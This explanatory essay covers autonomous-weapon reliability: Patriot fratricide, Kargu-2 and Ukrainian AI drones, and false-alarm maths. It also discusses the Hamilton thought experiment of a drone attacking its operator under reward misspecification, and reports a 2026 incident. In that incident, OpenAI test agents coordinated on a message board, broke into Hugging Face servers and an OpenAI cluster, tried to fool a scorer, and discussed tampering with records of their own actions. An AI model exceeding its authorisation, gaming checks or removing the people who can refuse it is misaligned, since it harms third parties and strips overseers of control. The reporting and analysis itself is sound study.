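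The US Navy's submarines have a particularly good safety record. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. Since then it has lost one submarine, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed SUBSAFE certification. The earlier rate of losses was therefore not an inevitable result of using complex machinery.

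According to Hawley, Patriot units fell well short of this standard. Their operators changed jobs before they became truly proficient, and their training discouraged the wariness that high-reliability organisations try to build. He also notes that such organisations often need a distinct culture that puts them at odds with the larger institution they belong to, so the Army could not simply copy one.

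But keeping water out of a submarine is a different problem from telling a friendly jet from a missile. Engineers can inspect a hull in port, while an air-defence crew has to identify an object it can't see, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it. The Navy's Aegis warships, which use computers to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, are a closer comparison, and their record is less reassuring. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected (TWZ, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Good organisation can probably make such mistakes much rarer, but the submarine record doesn't show that it can eliminate them in air defence.

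### What limited the number of deaths

Each Patriot missile flew only briefly and could hit only one aircraft, but Patriots still shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. The batteries did not run out of missiles. A Patriot launcher holds four of the older missiles or 16 PAC-3s, each battery has several launchers, and the generators can run for as long as the crew refuel them. A battery that kept misidentifying aircraft could have fired many more times.

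People stopped that by changing the procedures. Their first attempt, the standby rule, failed. It was in force when the F/A-18 was shot down ten days after the Tornado. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the war. This protected friendly aircraft, but it would have left little defence against ballistic missiles, which usually arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley points out that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

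Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt could have shot down far more aircraft. He notes that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The two shootdowns happened in the first 14 days of the war. At the same rate, there would have been about two more in the remaining 16 days of the Defense Science Board's 30-day period. But that rate comes from batteries whose crews could reject targets, and nobody has published how many mistakes those crews caught, so we can't use it to estimate how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have destroyed.

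Scharre also wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed in 2017. The Army had taught its crews to question the computer and added more oversight of decisions to fire, but he thought training was still too short. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software meant to fix many of the faults, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes kept happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

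## AI-guided attack drones in Libya and Ukraine

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a warhead and dives into its target. Unlike Patriot, it recognises people and vehicles with software trained on example images. A few lines in a 548-page United Nations report made it famous in 2021 as the first "killer robot" to hunt people in war, but those lines establish much less than the headlines claimed.

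### What the UN report said about the Kargu-2

In March 2020, forces loyal to the UN-backed government in Tripoli went on the offensive, with Turkish help, against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, the commander who had besieged the city. In a report on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of such systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

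This wording doesn't settle whether a Kargu-2 ever chose its own target. The word "or" means that ordinary piloted drones may have done the hunting, and "remotely" may mean that a person was in control. Even a drone that can attack without a data link may have been using one. The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The report's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to losses of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge took it to mean his soldiers. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints both texts.

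It is also unclear how the Panel could have known. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the experts worked mostly from a distance, because of the war and the pandemic, and that it is hard to tell whether a drone is flying autonomously unless someone intercepts its radio signals. The Panel cites confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies and social media for its whole account of how the fighting changed, but gives no separate source for the claim about autonomy.

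The manufacturer, state-owned STM, denied the claim. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel at any time before the strike. He said it uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. The company's brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, also states that the operator performs the strike. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021) that Kargu-2s had been used in combat in Libya several times, and that the drones flew to the target area by themselves but operators on the ground decided on each strike.

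All these people had reasons to deny the claim, and STM was hoping to export the drone. But the embargo made it awkward for Turkish sources to admit that the Kargu-2 had been in Libya at all, which makes their account somewhat more believable. STM's marketing counts against the denial, because the company said that Kargu drones could select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*. But an engineer who had worked on the Kargu told Federico Borsari, for his CEPA article, that it isn't programmed to attack without human supervision. So the Kargu-2 was in Libya and may have been able to choose its own targets, but nobody has publicly shown that it did so there.

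Even if a drone in Libya did attack without an operator, it did not go rogue. The UN report describes weapons that attacked the enemy troops their users wanted them to attack, which would not be an unintended engagement under the Pentagon's definition. That is nearly the opposite of a Business Insider headline about a "rogue killer drone" that hunted down a person "without being instructed to". The serious worry is that a drone with no operator may be unable to recognise soldiers who are surrendering.

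The Panel's list of weapons sent to the same side also includes a Harpy, which chooses which radar to attack, but the headlines were about the Kargu-2. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn gave The Verge a good reason to treat the two differently, which is that image recognition might mistake a child walking down the street for a soldier, but the child wouldn't be carrying a powerful radar for a Harpy to detect.

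### How terminal guidance works

Many AI-equipped drones in Ukraine use terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. They are often first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that a pilot flies by live video and crashes into the target. An FPV drone typically flies for 10 to 20 minutes. Its radio link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, because the enemy places jammers near likely targets and because trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

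Terminal guidance usually works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then puts a box around it and confirms the lock.
2. The software stores what the part of the image inside the box looks like.
3. In each new video frame, the software looks for the best match near the target's last position and moves the box there. It also updates the stored picture, because the target looks larger as the drone approaches.
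4. The software calculates the angle between the target and the drone's direction of flight, and steers to reduce it.
5. If the link fails, the software repeats steps 3 and 4 until the drone hits something.

The drone calculates the angle from the target's position in the image. Suppose the camera points straight ahead and covers 60 degrees with 640 pixels, so each pixel covers about 0.094 degrees (60/640). A target 64 pixels to the right of centre is about 6 degrees to the right, and the drone turns that way.

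A drone with this kind of guidance is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. At 20 metres a second it covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call it off during that time. The lock may jump to a similar passing vehicle, or the software may lose the target in smoke. But the drone is already close and heading for the target, so a mistake at this stage will usually do harm only nearby.

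STM, which makes the Kargu-2, also sells an FPV drone of this type. The company describes it as operator-controlled, with an "autonomous terminal diving capability supported by image processing".

Ukraine used a more ambitious version on 1 June 2025, when it attacked Russian bombers at their bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a 2025 newsletter article, agents of Ukraine's security service said that AI took over the planned flights when drones lost contact with their pilots. The Ukrainians had chosen the bombers in advance, so the software didn't have to decide what to attack. The same article describes small swarms that coordinate their own attacks under a single pilot. A Ukrainian officer said that a person sets the target and the drones do the rest.

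An army can defeat jamming without leaving the last stretch of the flight to software. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries video and commands without radio, so the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away up to the last moment. However, the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

### Drones that search for their own targets

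Other drones reportedly find and choose targets without a person. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had been used on a small scale to attack without human approval. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said Russia's V2U drone uses AI to search for and select targets. Neither claim is independent, since the first comes from the drone's manufacturer and the second from Russia's enemy. Russia's better-known Lancet, which can loiter for about 40 minutes, normally has an operator who picks the target on video.

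The most detailed claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy and concerns a test near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, which New Scientist made public in June 2026. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) identifies him as the chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said a military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Their instructions were to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

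Nobody could watch what the drones did. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The unit concluded that the AI drones had hit them, although other weapons could have done so in a heavily contested area. If one drone hit the truck and one hit each soldier, seven drones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing or attacked the wrong targets.

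Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test, and he said Ukraine never adopted the method more widely. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed the test and probably never will. The article says that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. The press made much the same claim about Libya five years earlier, and no independent evidence confirms either claim.

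Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but officials said the government was discussing with defence companies how it might relax the rule. The August article in Small Wars Journal describes the ban more broadly, as covering any use of AI in the final stage of interception. That description seems inconsistent with Ukraine's open use of terminal guidance.

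### What a hit rate measures

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar reported for CSIS that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. Her study relied partly on interviews with developers of such systems, who have an interest in the systems' reputation. Still, a large improvement is plausible if lost radio links cause many of the misses.

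These figures measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot picked. If a pilot locks on to a civilian van by mistake and the drone hits it, the guidance has worked. An 80% hit rate is therefore no evidence that software would choose the right target by itself.

Confirmed cases of drones choosing wrong targets would be better evidence, but confirming them is very hard. The drone destroys itself, and without a data link it leaves no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal points out. Someone who finds drone remains beside a burnt-out civilian car can seldom tell whether software or a pilot chose the car. Kallenborn notes that the Kargu-2 looks identical whether or not a person is controlling it. Even if investigators confirmed only a few mistakes from 2025 and 2026, that wouldn't show that mistakes are rare.

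Having a person approve each strike prevents attacks on the wrong targets only if that person wants to avoid them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators, who could see their victims on video, had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, killing almost 150 people.

### How learned recognition fails

A drone that recognises objects usually relies on a neural network, a program trained on many images in which people have labelled objects such as tanks, trucks and soldiers. The network gives each object it detects a score for each category, and a drone that chooses its own targets can attack anything with a high enough score. Raising the required score reduces false alarms but makes the drone miss more real targets.

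The network learns which shapes, textures and backgrounds went with each label in training, and these patterns may not hold in new conditions. A detector trained mostly on summer pictures may do badly in snow, smoke or low evening light. Some Russian crews have covered their tanks with metal sheets that make them look like sheds, and a detector trained on ordinary tanks might miss them. If engineers added pictures of these tanks to the training data, the detector might then mistake farm machinery under a metal roof for a tank.

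In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people by having it watch US Marines walk around. They then asked eight Marines to reach the system without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would presumably have noticed the Marines giggling under the box, but the system had learned what walking people looked like and missed this unfamiliar behaviour.

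Decoys cause the opposite mistake, in which the drone attacks something worthless. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Russian forces had spotted these decoys with ordinary drones, so people also mistake decoys for real weapons. An attack on a wooden launcher wastes a weapon but usually harms nobody, unless the decoy stands near a house.

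Kallenborn told The Verge that a study had shown that altering a single pixel could radically change a machine vision system's output. This is weaker evidence about war than it sounds, because the best-known experiment of this kind used tiny pictures, mostly 32 pixels wide, and the researchers searched for a pixel that would make the network misclassify them. An enemy can't edit individual pixels in a drone's camera, although paint, netting or an odd shape may have a similar effect.

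Benchmarks don't give a direct error rate for combat either. Borsari's article for CEPA, apparently from late 2023, reported that the best object detector had a mean average precision of 65% on the most popular test. Mean average precision combines missed objects, false alarms and how accurately the detector outlines each object, so this score doesn't mean the detector was wrong 35% of the time. The test also used everyday photographs. Newer detectors may have done better.

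### When real targets are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of its targets if few of the things it looks at are real ones. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy vehicles and 990 are harmless. Its detector recognises 90% of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects. It then produces

10 × 0.90 = 9 right alarms

and

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 wrong alarms.

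More than half the alarms are wrong, even though the detector correctly ignores 99% of the harmless objects. This is the same effect that made Patriot's alarms so unreliable when almost everything in the sky was friendly. In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are real targets, *d* the share of real targets that the detector finds, and *f* the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, then

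share of alarms that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*).

The table uses the same detector in areas with different numbers of real targets.

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 1% |

Where an army sends a drone can matter more than a modest improvement in its software. A detector that performs well in a test with equal numbers of tanks and cars may be dangerous in a town with one tank and hundreds of cars. Jamming adds to the risk because it can push a drone off course, and the drone may then start its search among civilians or its own army's troops.

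As with the radar-hunting drone, a person who checks the targets can prevent many mistaken attacks. If an operator rejected nine out of ten false alarms and no real targets, there would be about one attack on a harmless object for every nine on enemy vehicles.

Some false alarms do more harm than others. Some of the harmless objects near a front line are wrecks from earlier fighting, and a drone that dives into a burnt-out tank will probably hurt nobody. A drone that makes the same mistake in a village could hit a car with a family in it.

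### One warhead, a short flight and many drones

The endurance argument fits a single small attack drone well. The drone can attack only once, carries a small warhead, and has to come down within minutes. The Kargu-2 flies for up to 30 minutes and has an abort function and emergency self-destruction, according to the trade-show site DSA Exhibition. A faulty drone of this kind might kill several people, but it couldn't keep killing for a day.

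The detector in the example shows what short flights can and can't do when an army launches many such drones. Suppose that each drone has time to inspect 20 randomly chosen objects, attacks the first one its detector flags, and crashes harmlessly if it flags none. The chance that any one object leads to a right attack is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the chance that it leads to a wrong one is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Together these make 0.0189, so the chance that a drone attacks anything at all is

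1 − (1 − 0.0189)^20 ≈ 32%.

About 15% of drones hit an enemy vehicle, and 17% hit something harmless. If the army shortens each flight so that a drone can inspect only 10 objects, these figures fall to about 8% and 9%. Each drone is therefore safer, which is consistent with the endurance argument.

However, cutting endurance also makes each drone less useful by the same proportion. An army that wants to destroy 100 enemy vehicles needs about 660 drones with the longer flight or 1,210 with the shorter one. In both cases it should expect about 110 attacks on harmless objects. Cutting endurance reduces the total harm only if the army doesn't launch more drones to compensate.

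Armies can also launch drones in large numbers. The newsletter article quotes a claim by President Putin in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year. Most of these would not have chosen their own targets, but an army could add software that does so to some of them. If it launched 10,000 drones like those in the longer-flight example, it should expect about 1,660 wrong attacks, even though each drone could make at most one.

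As with the HARM, an army can stop launching single-use drones after one bad attack, but only if it learns that the attack was bad. With terminal guidance, the pilot has usually seen the target on video. After the test near Chasiv Yar, the unit had to send more drones to see what the first ones had hit. If an army launches hundreds at once, it may learn of a shared failure only after they have all attacked. Russia already attacks in waves. Colonel Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, told Janes in 2026 that at least once a week Ukraine faces a long-range attack that combines Shahed-type drones, missiles and loitering munitions linked by radio. He distinguished these attacks from true swarms.

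### Will full autonomy stay with the easy targets?

Borsari expects autonomous targeting to remain limited to tasks with plenty of reliable training data, military targets that are easy to tell from civilian ones, and low risk to bystanders. His examples in CEPA include destroying air defences, air-to-air combat, and strikes on enemy forces at or just behind the front. He also doubts that states want to use self-learning weapons without weighing the risk of escalation. If he is right, autonomous drones will mostly work in conditions like those in the bottom row of the table, where false alarms are rare.

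Ukraine's practice partly supports him. The bombers it attacked were large, distinctive aircraft parked at military bases, and Kokhanovskyy says "Terminator mode" was only ever a test. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic quoted by New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that drones work better with people in control. That is possible, but the army may also have dropped the idea because of the ban, or because it could not measure the results.

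Armies also have a selfish reason to stay with easy targets, because every false alarm wastes a drone. This reason gets weaker as drones get cheaper. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* mentions $500 drones that can destroy $5 million rocket launchers. At those prices, an army that lost 999 drones for each launcher it destroyed would still spend only $500,000 on drones, a tenth of the launcher's value. Cost alone would not stop the army from sending drones into places where most alarms are false, so it would hold back only if it cared about what the other 999 hit.

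People are also among the hardest targets to judge. In June 2025, Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground drone carrying 138 pounds of explosives, and video from drones overhead showed them holding up cardboard signs. The Ukrainians watching could accept the surrender. A drone programmed to destroy everything it encountered would need to recognise a cardboard sign, and such signs are probably rare in its training data.

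Borsari's prediction may have been easier to believe when autonomy meant buying a special weapon such as the Harpy. The August article in Small Wars Journal points out that a software update can greatly expand what an existing weapon does, while military rules and procurement are still designed for weapons that change little after purchase. A drone that already recognises vehicles and can steer itself into one may need little new hardware to attack without an operator's approval. Whether it requires that approval could then depend on a setting that a unit under heavy jamming has good reason to change.

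## The simulated drone that killed its operator, and AI agents that exceeded their instructions

Nobody has reported any of the drones in Libya or Ukraine attacking its own operator. The best-known story of one doing so comes from a 2023 conference talk, and the speaker soon said it had never happened, even in a simulation. Three years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The agents were not weapons, but this is the closest real event to the story in the talk.

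### What Colonel Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the future of air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised the talks for the Society. Its original text, which Willison (2023) quotes, says that "one simulated test" involved a drone with orders to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each attack. According to that text, training had reinforced the destruction of sites, so the drone treated the operator's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

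Later in the story, after training had taught the drone that it would lose points for killing its operator, it began destroying the communication tower the operator used to hold it back, according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*.

Hamilton then told the Society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the Society's correction, in which Hamilton says "We've never run that experiment" but calls the outcome plausible. The Air Force would have had a reason to deny an embarrassing test, but nobody has produced evidence that one took place.

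The story was easy to believe because Hamilton was in charge of AI testing and the Society's summary presented his example as a test result, under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer network in the Terminator films. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* says the hypothetical "came across as an actual simulation that went wrong". Trade publications repeated it as a real test, including Defence Connect in *Skynet goes rogue*. The press was reporting the retraction by 3 June, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) records, but the original version had already spread widely.

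### When a refusal costs points

Hamilton's point about rewards doesn't depend on whether anyone ran the test. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions in training and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly. Suppose a simulated drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and loses none for disobedience. It finds ten sites, and the operator refuses permission to attack four of them. The drone scores 60 if it obeys and 100 if it destroys all ten.

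If the drone could fire despite a refusal, it would score 100 and gain nothing by attacking the operator. The operator is an obstacle only if a refusal stops the missile, for instance by locking the launcher. Suppose a refusal does lock the launcher, and the launcher stays unlocked when no refusal arrives. Suppose also that attacking the operator or the radio tower takes as long as attacking one site. Finally, suppose the drone could instead hide from the radio signal behind a ridge, but could reach only eight sites from there.

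| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Score with no penalty | Score with a 100-point penalty for harming the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every refusal | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator first | 9 | 90 | −10 |
| Destroys the radio tower first | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Stays behind the ridge | 8 | 80 | 80 |

The penalty makes killing the operator the worst choice, but destroying the tower still scores more than obeying. If the designers also penalise destroying the tower, the drone scores highest by flying behind the ridge, where a refusal can't reach it. They would have to think of every way the drone could block a refusal and penalise each one.

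They would also have to get the size of the penalty right. If the operator refuses *v* sites worth *r* points each, and removing the operator costs *c* points in lost time and *P* points in penalties, then removing the operator pays whenever

*v* × *r* > *c* + *P*.

With four refusals, the inequality becomes 40 > 10 + *P*, so any penalty above 30 points is enough to protect the operator. With eight refusals, the penalty would have to exceed 70 points. A 50-point penalty therefore protects an operator who refuses four times but not one who refuses eight times.

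In a better design, the launcher unlocks only when an approval arrives, so a drone that kills its operator can't fire at anything and scores zero. Patriot's semi-automatic mode works this way. According to the Society's summary, a person gave the "final go/no go", which suggests that Hamilton's drone needed approval too. If so, killing the operator would have stopped it from scoring, and the story doesn't quite work as told.

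One drawback of requiring approval is that jamming the drone's link to its operator prevents it from attacking. Another is that a drone that earns points for approved attacks could gain by misleading the operator, for example by sending a picture that leaves out the hospital next to the target.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Hamilton's drone is an example of reward misspecification, in which the score used in training doesn't match what the designers want. The system can then earn a high score without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. In a real but harmless case from OpenAI's early research, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

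Goal misgeneralisation is also a specification failure, but it can happen even if the score is right. The system learns a rule that earns full marks in training but differs from the one its designers intended, and the difference shows only in new conditions. Suppose designers reward a drone for obeying its operator, but in every training exercise the operator refuses permission to attack only sites next to a building marked with a red cross. The drone may learn to avoid red crosses rather than to obey. It would then attack a site that the operator had refused for any other reason.

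Colijn and Podar (2025) apply both ideas to weapons in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In one scenario, a system is meant to reduce enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire, and it attacks building sites and fireworks. In another, a surveillance drone tracks aid convoys instead of enemy troops, though an ordinary recognition error could also cause that. They conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons. Their scenarios are all hypothetical, so they show how control might fail but not how often.

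Software provides better evidence. The research organisation METR searched the written reasoning of AI models for signs of cheating on its tests. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says the models were aware that users didn't want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. So a system that understands what people want won't always do it.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by other researchers that gives a model programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating. When the researchers added an option to abort, cheating fell from 54% to 9%. This suggests that some of the cheating happened because the model had no acceptable way to give up.

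The second experiment, Missing Boundary, varied three things over 1,800 runs: how much pressure the agent was under to reach its goal, whether its restrictions had been weakened, and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Pressure alone did not lead the agents to cause effects outside their limits. They did so only when their restrictions were weakened and they had an opportunity, and the effects disappeared when the researchers restored the restrictions.

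### What a weapon would need to behave like this

A weapon would need at least three things to act like Hamilton's drone. It would have to learn from a reward like the one above, or pursue a similar score in some other way. It would need some model of its operator, including the fact that the operator's messages can prevent an attack. And it would need to be free to aim at things nobody had listed as targets, such as its own side's radio tower.

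Nothing public suggests that any of the weapons described so far has all three. Patriot's software used hand-written rules in 2003. A Harpy looks for radar signals and has no model of its crew. The recognition software in attack drones generally learns from labelled pictures, not from points awarded for destroying targets. It might mistake the operator for an enemy soldier, but it couldn't infer that killing the operator would end refusals.

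Weapons research has come closest to meeting the first condition. DARPA has used reinforcement learning to train software that flew an experimental F-16 in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board. Language models, which armed forces are also starting to use, come closer to meeting the second, because they can reason in words about the people and programs that check their work. The agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 reasoned this way at length, and they turned out to have far more freedom to act than OpenAI intended.

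### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its agents could break into software. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other.

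METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used the already public GPT-5.6 Sol.

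The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports any physical harm.

### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

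(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Bouke calculates the same ratio. It doesn't prove that impossibility caused the misbehaviour, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board, but it is hard to explain the difference without it.

Early accounts, including a July report in Fortune (2026), said the agents broke into Hugging Face to search its datasets for solutions that would help them pass the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags, but they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and the attack on Hugging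 Face gained them nothing.

METR's account of the motive is more detailed than OpenAI's, which still emphasises the search for solutions. METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But its investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate.

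Training had probably encouraged the behaviour. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely in future. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This is reward misspecification, because OpenAI wanted the agent to write the software itself but rewarded it for copying.

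The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but added "Yet goal solution". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then went ahead as if a person in charge had approved it. A minority refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and then wrote "We won't". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

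This was a specification failure, because the agents pursued a high score in a way that OpenAI did not want, and a control failure, because OpenAI didn't stop them in time. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the METR report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least a fifth of those METR studied expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, but in the reasoning METR examined, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer. The agents had no hostile aim, but they worked around restrictions in ways that no malfunctioning missile could. The scorer was an obstacle to them, much as the operator was to Hamilton's drone.

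People disagree about how worrying the incident is. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "outlier scenario" that depended on several unusual conditions, including impossible tasks and very long runs. In early experiments afterwards, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software setup it uses for customers. Yet OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, giving the personal view of one of the METR report's investigators, uses the same phrase and adds that it "might be the last one we get". The two assessments are compatible, because safeguards that work well don't help where nobody has switched them on.

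### How it ended

The attack probably did not end because the agents ran out of computing budget. METR found that many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents shut them down, because they had written nothing to suggest that their budgets were about to run out at the same time. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some of them noted that their credentials no longer worked, and waited.

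Other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems for almost another week. The table follows OpenAI's account of the shutdown.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity; agents gained full control of one of its research clusters |
| 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and stopped the ExploitGym tests |
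| 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI shut down one more version, which it had found later |

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym test. The staff on call traced the activity to agents using a message board but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

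### Endurance without a fuel tank

Unlike a drone in the air, software can run for as long as someone supplies it with computing power. Its limits are its computing budget, its access to other systems and people's ability to shut it down.

The budget is the closest equivalent to fuel. OpenAI gave some agents enough to work for days, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. Bouke treats the number of attempts an agent gets much as the earlier example treated a Harpy's flight time. Suppose that a task is impossible, and that at each attempt an agent has a chance *e* of doing something out of bounds and a chance *g* of safely giving up. If these chances stay constant, then

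chance of going out of bounds within *K* attempts = *e* / (*e* + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)^*K*].

The table uses an invented value of 1% for *e*.

| Chance of safely giving up at each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 9% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

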